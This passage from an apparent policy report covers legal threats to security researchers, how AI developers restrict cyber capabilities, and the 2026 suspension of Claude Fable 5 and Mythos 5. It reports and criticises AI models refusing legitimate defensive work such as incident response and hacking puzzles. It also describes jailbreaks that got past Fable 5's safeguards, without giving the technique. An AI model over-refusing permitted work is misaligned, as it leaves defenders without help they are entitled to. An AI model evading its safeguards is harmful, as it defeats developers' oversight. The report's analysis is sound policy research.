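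The British government has promised something similar, but its plans are much narrower. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a "statutory defence", meaning one written into the law, for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, Computer Weekly reported. The King's Speech in May 2026 included plans to amend the Act. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* then described the details, based on people whom officials had briefed:

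- The defence would cover only scanning of systems connected to the internet.
- Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability.
- They would have to do the work personally, without directing junior staff or automated tools.
- Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify. About 300 people hold it, or 0.4% of the country's security workforce.

A researcher who stopped at that point could not prove that the flaw was real, and system owners routinely want proof before they act. The government reportedly worries that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. The concern is fair, but British industry bodies say that several countries with looser laws have had no trouble prosecuting criminals. Their list includes Germany, where researchers make much the same complaints, so some of these comparisons may make other countries' laws look better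 than they are. The Home Office said it would keep refining the proposal.

### What the surveys found

*Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* reports a 2016 survey by a working group that NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, had convened. *Under Pressure*, by the journalists Doe and Whittaker (2026), reports their pilot survey on threats from companies, governments and criminals.

| Study | Who answered | Main results |
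|---|---|---|
| NTIA | 414 researchers, about half in the United States | 60% named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a software maker; 92% generally coordinated disclosure anyway |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | 110 vulnerability researchers | 49% had feared legal action; 38% agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a target; 22% had received a threat |
| Doe and Whittaker | 90 researchers and 22 journalists | About half had received a legal threat; 63% of those threatened did not retract or change their work; 44% said fear of threats had affected it |

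Most researchers evidently carry on despite the fear. In the NTIA survey, only 4%, or about 17 people, said they typically told nobody about the flaws they found. But the question was about usual practice, so the 4% would not include someone who reported nine flaws and kept quiet about a tenth. Poor communication also disrupted cooperation. More than a quarter of respondents had published a flaw because the software maker missed a deadline.

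Gamero-Garrido and colleagues took the most care to avoid leading their respondents, placing legal concerns among four other possible reasons for avoiding a target, such as a lack of data or computing power. People were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with the legal reason as with the others. Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. A quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a target. Just over half of those who had feared it said the fear had led them to change or drop a project. They make up about 26% of the whole sample, well below the 38% in the table.

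Doe and Whittaker's 44% is weaker evidence about the law because it covers fear of criminals as well as lawsuits, and includes journalists. One security organisation avoided mentioning a particular gang for a time because it feared violence against staff and their families, which no change to a hacking law would have prevented.

Figures from British industry are harder to find. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform of the Computer Misuse Act, launched a survey in 2024 so that ministers would be "convinced of the necessity of this update". It has not reported the results on its news pages. In any case, a survey announced with that aim will attract people who already support reform.

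### Asking for permission

Permission from the owner removes much of the legal risk, so Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also tested how easy permission was to get. Two academics and two independent researchers wrote to 75 makers of consumer software and electronics, asking to test one product from each. Fifteen agreed, but only two of them did so without conditions, and four wanted editorial control over the published results.

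Academics got permission much more often than independent researchers, from 13 of 33 companies compared with 2 of 20. These counts exclude companies that might never have received the request and exchanges that the study's own team ended. Most companies never answered the independents. The study had only four researchers, so their personal reputations could account for part of the gap. Still, if AI developers choose trusted users in the same way, volunteer software maintainers will find it hard to get vetted access even when the written rules allow it.

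### How much research is lost

Only about 8% of the 1,369 people whom Gamero-Garrido and colleagues invited gave usable answers. If nobody else on the list had ever received a threat, the true rate would be under 2% instead of 22%. That is an extreme assumption, but people with a bad experience are more likely to answer such a survey. Doe and Whittaker expected the same bias in their own survey and were surprised that 23% of respondents had never received a threat of any kind.

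Even an accurate count of researchers who fear legal action would not show how many discoveries were lost, because none of the surveys asked how many projects people had dropped. If the 38% who had avoided a target each gave up one project in 50, total research would fall by less than 1%, but if they each gave up one in three, it would fall by about 13%. Those two losses would have very different effects in the simple race between attackers and defenders. Many researchers presumably moved to another product, which reduces the total loss but leaves fewer people checking the most litigious companies' products, while criminals who ignore the law can still search those products for flaws.

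Interviews and case lists describe the harm in detail but cannot show how common it is. Some of Park and Thomas's participants had found flaws and told nobody, for fear of the consequences. Three said that people had offered them life-changing sums for these private stockpiles. A stolen or purchased stockpile would help attackers directly, so this may be the most serious harm in the literature. Disclose.io's summary says stockpiling is happening "at scale", but a sample of 36 people chosen because they had experienced legal risk cannot establish that. The running lists of threats on *Legal Threats* and *Security Research Threats* contain only incidents that became known, so they miss projects that people quietly abandoned.

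Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, have grown, which suggests that the laws have not deterred research in general. HackerOne's reporting programmes and Vercel's firewall contest both flourished under the same basic statutes. But a bounty programme normally gives researchers permission to test, and the Open Technology Institute describes some programmes as an attempt to reduce legal fear. Their success shows that researchers will work where they have permission, but it is little evidence of whether the laws deter research on products whose makers refuse it.

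### Whether exemptions reduced the fear

Neither trend across the surveys is good evidence about the exemptions. Reported fear fell from 60% in 2016 to 49% in 2017 and 44% in 2026, but the three questions were too different for the decline to mean much. The share who had received a legal threat rose from 22% in 2017 to about half in 2026, but Doe and Whittaker had advertised their survey as one about threats, while Gamero-Garrido and colleagues had recruited from mailing lists.

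Park and Thomas's interviews are more useful here because they took place between November 2024 and January 2026, after the Justice Department's policy and several rounds of DMCA exemptions. Pisaniello and colleagues report that the DMCA exemption did not always resolve participants' worries, and that researchers doubted whether improvements based on informal decisions or nonbinding guidance would last. The exemptions also don't change contract law, which was participants' most frequent concern. A researcher who is safe from federal prosecution could still receive a letter threatening a lawsuit over the terms of service.

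The exemptions have probably made prosecution less likely without removing most of the fear. Portugal is a good place to measure the effect because its exemption is part of the criminal law and has a clear starting date. Its national cybersecurity authority could count reports from independent researchers before and after April 2026 and compare the change with a neighbouring country's. An increase would be better evidence of the exemption's effect than another survey of people's worries.

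### Research that uses AI

AI tools make it harder to decide who is responsible for a test. The reported British plan would protect only tests that an accredited person carries out personally, and The Record found that the plan had not addressed work by AI agents. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 told Computer Weekly that the Act exposes British researchers to criminal risk for automated work that attackers do with no comparable obstacle. Her claim applies the fourth premise, that defenders lose more than attackers, to criminal law. It is plausible for attackers abroad, because British police can rarely reach them.

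Disclose.io (2026) examined ten US state AI bills in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* and found that none protects researchers who use AI. Michigan's bill would require large developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". That wording could add to the pressure on developers to block requests that resemble the early stages of an attack.

The 2016 and 2017 surveys were too early to cover refusals by AI models, and Doe and Whittaker asked about threats from people and organisations. A new survey could cover which tasks a model had refused, whether another tool had worked and how long switching had taken. It could also avoid a weakness of the legal surveys, because refused requests are recorded in the developer's logs.

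## Controlled tests: what safeguards block and what they cost defenders

Testers can send an AI model hundreds of requests and count the refusals, whereas surveys depend on what researchers remember and choose to report. These counts are evidence about the second premise in the case against restriction, that rules and safeguards cannot reliably tell attack from defence. Refusal rates differ greatly by task. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs of a set of hacking puzzles but only 5 of 93 runs of a break-in investigation.

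### How developers restrict a capability

Developers have four main methods, which they can combine:

- They can remove material about attacks from the training data, so that the model learns less about them.
- They can train the model to refuse certain requests.
- They can run classifiers that check requests and answers while people use the model.
- They can route a blocked request to a weaker model, so that the user gets a poorer answer instead of none.

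Removing data is probably the only one of these safeguards that lasts once a developer publishes a model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, notes that classifiers, monitoring and bans only work if the developer controls access to the model. Anyone with the weights can often undo refusal training easily. Safeguards hardly impeded the institute's tests of recent open-weight models.

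Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a two-stage classifier. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a conversation). Anything that looks related to cybersecurity goes to a separate AI model, whose verdict is combined with the probe's to decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained this second model on exchanges that break its rules and on evasion attempts generated by its automated testers.

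On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, so a defender who triggers the classifier by mistake loses only the difference in ability between the two. For investigating break-ins, that difference may be very small. In the test by Kassianik and colleagues, Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points and the original Fable 5 earned 88.4%. That result makes Opus 4.8 look better than it is, because the exercise has been public since 2017 and Opus 4.8 could earn 50% without looking at any evidence, compared with 15% for Fable 5.

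The loss is larger for exploits. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, so its scores show what the classifiers block. According to Anthropic, it wrote a working exploit in 98% of trials on a Firefox test, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model. In a test on open-source projects, both models found flaws in about 79% of trials, but Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program's execution on 17 targets and Opus 5 on 4. Mythos 5.1's advantage seems to be mostly in exploiting flaws, so defenders who only want to find them lose less from the restriction than the model's reputation suggests.

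### What a stricter threshold costs

A classifier in effect scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the threshold score at which to block. Suppose users send 100,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A lenient threshold catches 80% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate ones, while a strict threshold catches 99% and wrongly blocks 10%. These numbers are invented for illustration.

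| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, answered | Legitimate, blocked | Legitimate, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 800 | 200 | 1,980 | 97,020 |
| Strict | 990 | 10 | 9,900 | 89,100 |

The strict threshold stops 190 more harmful requests but also blocks 7,920 more legitimate ones, or about 42 for each extra harmful request. This trade-off could be justified if a few of the 190 would have led to serious attacks, but may not be if the attackers could get the same answer from another model.

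About 91% of the requests that the strict threshold blocks are legitimate, even though the classifier is right about most requests of either kind. This happens because legitimate requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. The share depends heavily on that ratio, which statisticians call the base rate:

| Harmful share of all requests | Legitimate share of what the strict threshold blocks |
|---|---|
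| 1 in 10 | 48% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% |

Very few people who ask a model to debug a program are attackers, while a much larger share of those who ask for ransomware presumably are. The same error rate therefore does far more damage in routine coding. A developer can reduce the damage by being lenient about debugging and strict about malware. This requires a classifier that can tell those two subjects apart, which is much easier than telling an attacker from a defender.

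The table does not account for how people react to being blocked. Attackers can reword a request until it gets through, so the share of misuse that a classifier catches tends to fall after release.

Irregular, an AI security company, accepts in its 2024 article *Navigating Dual-Use* that any policy will make both kinds of error, and it suggests responses between allowing and refusing. A developer could answer but monitor the account, or answer only after checking who the user is. Irregular also suggests refusing to write exploits for flaws that have just become public while allowing them for older flaws that most people should have patched. That rule would somewhat slow both attackers and defenders who need to test a new patch.

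### Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic published a list in July 2026 of what it wanted Fable 5's classifiers to block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, evading security tools, sending out stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models would miss | Block until better access controls exist |
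| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, patching known flaws, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart | Allow |

Theori's work on Copy Fail would fall mostly in the high-risk category. Anthropic describes such activities as "part of the day-to-day work of cybersecurity professionals" and says that legitimate use differs from harmful use in who does the work and with what permission. Anthropic thus comes close to conceding the second premise for the whole category. It also acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, but judges that these are much more useful to attackers.

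Anthropic blocks some legitimate requests on purpose. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably harmless, and calls this zone a "safety margin". The margin is meant to contain jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that gets a little past the boundary will probably unlock only something harmless. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than for any earlier model, and expected the extra refusals to frustrate users.

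After the June suspension, Anthropic added a classifier aimed at one reported jailbreak. According to Anthropic, it stops that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The announcement does not include a rate for the extra false alarms. Even a small increase would matter because much of the model's use is coding. If developers sent 10 million coding requests a day, blocking an extra 0.1% would interrupt 10,000 requests.

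At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes genuine misuse, so it is an upper limit on the disruption to legitimate users. It is also an average over all users, including those who never ask about security. If 6% of sessions were security work, the safeguards could have triggered in 80% of them and still stayed under 5% overall.

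One early tester's experience fits that possibility. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the magazine CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine incident-response and forensics tasks to Opus 4.8, according to an article reposted on longform.social. Anthropic lists incident response as benign. One person's first impressions can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that security topics in general triggered the classifiers.

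SC Media reported that the safeguards blocked every offensive task when testers made no attempt to evade them. When Anthropic's automated attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back a step whenever it was blocked, it succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of those tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones.

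Fable 5.1 shows that a developer can change which security tasks a model refuses. It lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but still refuses to look for them in compiled binaries, the form in which companies usually sell it. Anthropic reasons that people who have the source are more often defenders. This is sensible, since owners and maintainers usually have the source and attackers on commercial software usually don't. But the rule prevents a hospital from using the model to check compiled software it has bought, and it still lets attackers look for vulnerabilities in open-source software such as Linux.

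To measure false alarms, Anthropic sampled real security traffic from two older models and had an AI model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 also missed some of the attempts to find flaws in binaries that the company wanted to block, which is the trade-off in the invented table above. The company's own policy determined which sessions counted as defensive, so the test measures how well the classifiers follow that policy. Blocking a penetration tester whose work the policy rules out would not count as a false alarm.

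### Removing the training data

The Chinese company Moonshot tried a different method with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training. *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, adds that the company removed it from both the training text and the environments in which the model practised tasks. Moonshot wanted to preserve general programming skill.

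The company compared two versions of the model on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over its predecessor. A model that programs well can apparently work out much of what the missing material would have taught it. The cuts also did little to limit attackers' options, because attackers could get the higher score by using DeepSeek's model.

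The released model may also have become worse at defence, but neither Constantin nor InternetUA gives scores for the two versions on patching, log analysis or incident response. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. This suggests that it can still program well, but without a score for the uncut version, nobody can tell how much the removal reduced its programming skill. Defenders probably lost something, because the exploitation test includes finding flaws, which they also need to do. According to InternetUA, Moonshot says open weights let more organisations check their own software, but those organisations got the weaker version.

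Moonshot could settle the question by running both versions on an investigation exercise like the one Kassianik and colleagues used. Data removal affects attackers and defenders alike. A hosted model's developer can switch off a classifier for a hospital's security team, but after data removal the team would need a different model.

### How often models refuse defenders

In 2024, CyberSecEval 2 measured false refusals on synthetic security prompts, and OR-Bench, a general benchmark, measured excessive refusal on all subjects. In 2025, FORTRESS measured both excessive refusal and jailbreaks. All three tested models that developers have since replaced.

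*Defensive Refusal Bias*, the study based on a college cyber defence competition, used real requests but also tested models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of them, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. *Defensive Refusal Bias* also breaks the refusals down by task:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
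| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

*Defensive Refusal Bias* counted refusals by searching the answers for set phrases. Three people who checked 200 answers found fewer refusals than the search had, so the paper treats its rates as upper bounds. Some requests looked like attacks. To train a team, one student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The request was legitimate because of who sent it and whose network it was, but a model could verify neither.

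Penetration-testing studies of models of about the same age found far fewer refusals. *PentestEval* (2025) recorded 6 refusals in 648 attempts (0.93%) to have models write or revise exploits, and none when models gathered weaknesses or chose an attack. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran 400 penetration tests with four models, including versions of Claude and Gemini, and found no refusal that persisted after one further prompt. An earlier draft of that paper mistakenly counted capacity failures on Anthropic's servers as refusals, and so reported that Claude refused 42% of the time. Other published counts could contain similar errors.

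The strongest hosted models of mid-2026 behaved differently. Kassianik and colleagues gave models 39 puzzles from hacking competitions. They also had the models use a company's logs to answer 31 questions about two simulated incidents. Each model tried each puzzle and question three times.

| Model | Hacking puzzles refused | Investigations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 of 117 | 5 of 93 |
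| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 of 117 | 0 of 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 of 117 | 0 of 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 117 | 2 of 93 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash (open weights) | 0 of 117 | 0 of 93 |

These safeguards clearly separated attack tasks from investigation, but not attackers from defenders. The puzzles are legal exercises with no victim, and security teams train on them. Fable 5 refused them all, even those about cryptography or forensics. DeepSeek's model solved 86.4% of the puzzles, and an attacker could use it, as could a defender with the hardware or permission to do so.

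Safeguards also interrupt programmers who aren't doing security work as such. *Permission Denied* (2026) gave coding agents 89 tasks under security policies of varying strictness. Developers' safeguards ended 73 attempts, including 51 that might otherwise have succeeded. Blocks were no more common under stricter policies. One task involving a secret in vulnerable software triggered both Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards every time, which suggests that safeguards repeatedly block particular kinds of work.

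### Whether it helps to state permission

A defender's obvious response to a refusal is to explain that the work is authorised. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, the 2024 models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Removing the mention lowered the rate to 13.7%. Part of that fall could be chance, because a model may answer the same request differently when asked again, and the study does not report resending the original requests unchanged.

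Its most dramatic figure is a 50% refusal rate for requests that contained both an attack-related word and a claim of authorisation. This figure deserves less weight because the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

The 400 penetration tests suggest the opposite, because every one of them described the work as authorised and the models went ahead. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* included no tests without that claim, so it cannot show that the claim made the models comply. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. This helps honest testers, but attackers can make the same claim, so a model that believes it loses much of its protection. If the model ignores such claims, it treats hired testers as attackers. Developers can avoid this problem by checking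 something outside the conversation, as they do when they lift refusals for users who have passed an identity check.

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) also regards reliable verification as impossible and proposes judging requests by their target instead. Models would always refuse to help with offensive security work against government, healthcare, power and transport systems. Attacks on these systems would do the most harm, but their owners also most need penetration tests, and a tester hired by a hospital would get no help.

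Earlier messages also affect the answer. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) compared making 150 realistic security requests directly with making them during a conversation. Overall, models fully complied less often when a request was split into smaller steps, though the effect varied between models. On this evidence, splitting up a request helps attackers less than Linder and colleagues' concession suggested, but defenders who work through a problem step by step may also get less help.

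### The second premise, task by task

| Task | Can safeguards separate attack from defence? |
|---|---|
| Log analysis and investigating a break-in | Mostly yes |
| Debugging, secure coding and patching known flaws | Mostly yes, but a wide safety margin still blocks some of it |
| Malware analysis and system hardening | Unclear, because the published rates come from 2024 models |
| Finding unknown flaws | No, although access to source code is a rough guide |
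| Writing exploits and penetration testing | No, not from the request alone |
| Building ransomware or using stolen data | Mostly yes, since few defenders need help with it |

The premise is therefore weakest for incident responders, the people usually pictured as defenders, and strongest for the engineers and testers Rohlf wanted the term to include. Developers can still block legitimate work where the premise fails, as Anthropic's safety margin does, but they can correct this without helping attackers much. A better classifier won't help where the premise holds, because an attacker and a defender may send exactly the same words.

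Even for exploits, a developer doesn't have to treat every request alike. A proof of concept is code that shows a flaw is real, often by making the program crash. Some are much easier than others to turn into a working attack, and *CyberDualEval* (2026) rates them by how easy this is and measures how much each one helps. For the group rated easiest, giving DeepSeek's model the proof of concept raised its successful exploits from 15 of 27 to 26 of 27. For the group one step below, the increase was only from 14 of 24 to 17 of 24. The pattern is not uniform, however, as another model, MiMo, gained more in the lower group, going from 11 to 18 of 24.

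*CyberDualEval* lets each developer decide how strict to be and tests whether models refuse more often as requests become more dangerous. A developer that graded refusals this way could give a volunteer maintainer most proofs of concept but withhold those that are nearly finished attacks. The maintainer would still lose help with the most dangerous flaws, which most need a tested patch.

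## A natural experiment: the 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Controlled tests count refusals, but they cannot show what happens to defenders when a strong model becomes unavailable. In June 2026 a US government order about foreign users led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. This was a natural experiment, meaning an event outside researchers' control that changes conditions for some people, who can then be compared with others or with themselves beforehand. The suspension is good evidence about who lost access and how fast, but poor evidence about whether attackers gained anything.

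### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the early-access programme for defenders. By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found they could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards.

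Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and that they referred him to the Treasury Secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called the administration that evening and the next morning.

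The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company, until further notice, to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign staff in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, notes that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

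The letter did not ban American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people register for such a service with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had switched off both models for all customers.

Two weeks later, Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained suspended. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his second letter, dated 26 June, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from Disclose.io, reports that the annex listed about 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and that the list was secret.

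Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

The first letter was meant to restrict access to the models by nationality, but it resulted in everyone losing access. The second restored access to Mythos 5 based on employer, so a foreign engineer at an approved company could use it again, but an American volunteer who maintained widely used software could not.

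### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule.

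The letter rested on two grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

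Lawyers called the order novel mainly because it treated the use of a hosted model as an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends text and gets text back, but never receives the model's weights. Commerce had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and companies had relied on this. The Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use, would hardly be necessary if Commerce already had that power. The order's reach was also hard to reconcile with the second ground, because the regulation concerns a short list of countries and the order covered Canadians as well as Russians.

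One possible answer from Commerce is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs and so gradually gains its abilities. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not an export, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. The comparison may understate the problem, since distillation is a practical method that Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of using.

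Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that an answer that helps someone build an attack tool might itself count as controlled technology. On that theory, Commerce could restrict particular answers, but whether it could justify blocking every use by every foreigner would depend on how well Anthropic's safeguards worked. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework "facially plausible", but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later, which probably made the case much less urgent.

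### What officials said they feared

David Sacks, who advises the president on technology, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, he wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model, and that the government then acted "reluctantly". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to Anthropic who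 said the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official gave a different reason on the first night, saying the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. A government that knows its networks are weak has good reason to want time to fix them, but the order also took the model away from people who were doing that work. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some analysts at the National Security Agency had lost Mythos 5. It also cited a journalist's account that the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, could no longer use Mythos at all. One of Defense One's sources thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions.

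Officials were also worried about foreign access before Fable 5 came out. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had shown the administration a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls, so Amazon's finding may have triggered an order that part of the government already wanted. An export rule fits the worry about foreign access better than it fits the jailbreak, which an American criminal could also have used.

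Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the centre's researchers have since tested both the original and the improved safeguards and consider them "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic is reporting their view fairly, the government's own testers rated the original safeguards more highly than the order implied.

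### Tests on other models

Anthropic checked whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report, and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, all identified the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, and the eight it names include the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

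For these flaws, the third premise in the case against restriction holds completely, because an attacker who lost Fable 5 could download Kimi K2.7 and get the same help. The tests are weaker evidence that the jailbreak was harmless. Anthropic had called the flaws it saw in a demonstration minor and "relatively simple", and a test on easy flaws cannot show whether the same technique would have helped with hard ones. Officials were worried about the gap between Fable 5 as released and the full abilities of Mythos. One of them told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar that Mythos had set.

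Settling the matter would have required someone independent to test the technique on tasks that only Mythos can do and publish the result. Anthropic reports that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it was judging its own product while its business was at stake. The officials had at least as much reason to publish technical evidence, but offered none to support their claim. The public evidence better supports Anthropic's account of the report.

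### Moussouris and the open letter

Anthropic sent Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model did ordinary bug-fixing for them. Defenders find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and Moussouris argues that a model cannot lose the behaviour in the report without becoming worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. She concluded that there was no meaningful way to fix the model's behaviour.

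That prediction was half right. Anthropic's new classifier stops the technique almost every time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests, as Moussouris had warned. She calls the result "friendly fire" in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, and expects other American developers to tighten their safeguards to avoid a similar order. She has long experience of this kind of rule, having helped negotiate the exemptions for defenders in the Wassenaar controls, and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

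Many of her colleagues agreed without having seen the report. On Sunday 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, sent an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. The letter had over 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, and more than a hundred by 16 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). SC Media counted 126 in the days after the letter went out. At least 26 of those signatories were current or former heads of security.

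The letter's signatories wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", but also that models of the Mythos class are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security start-up, complained that these statements contradict each other. His objection has some merit, because if other models are nearly as good, attackers and defenders can both switch to them and lose little from a suspension.

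Both statements can be true of different tasks. GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 may have been an adequate replacement for reviewing a file of source code. There may have been no replacement for the hardest work. Stamos told Axios that only Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous chain of attacks. But Korman noted that most defenders could not get Mythos in the first place.

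### What defenders lost

| Group | 12 to 25 June | 26 to 30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of Fable 5 | No access | No access | Restored |
| Approved US organisations using Mythos 5 | No access | Anthropic restoring access | Restored |
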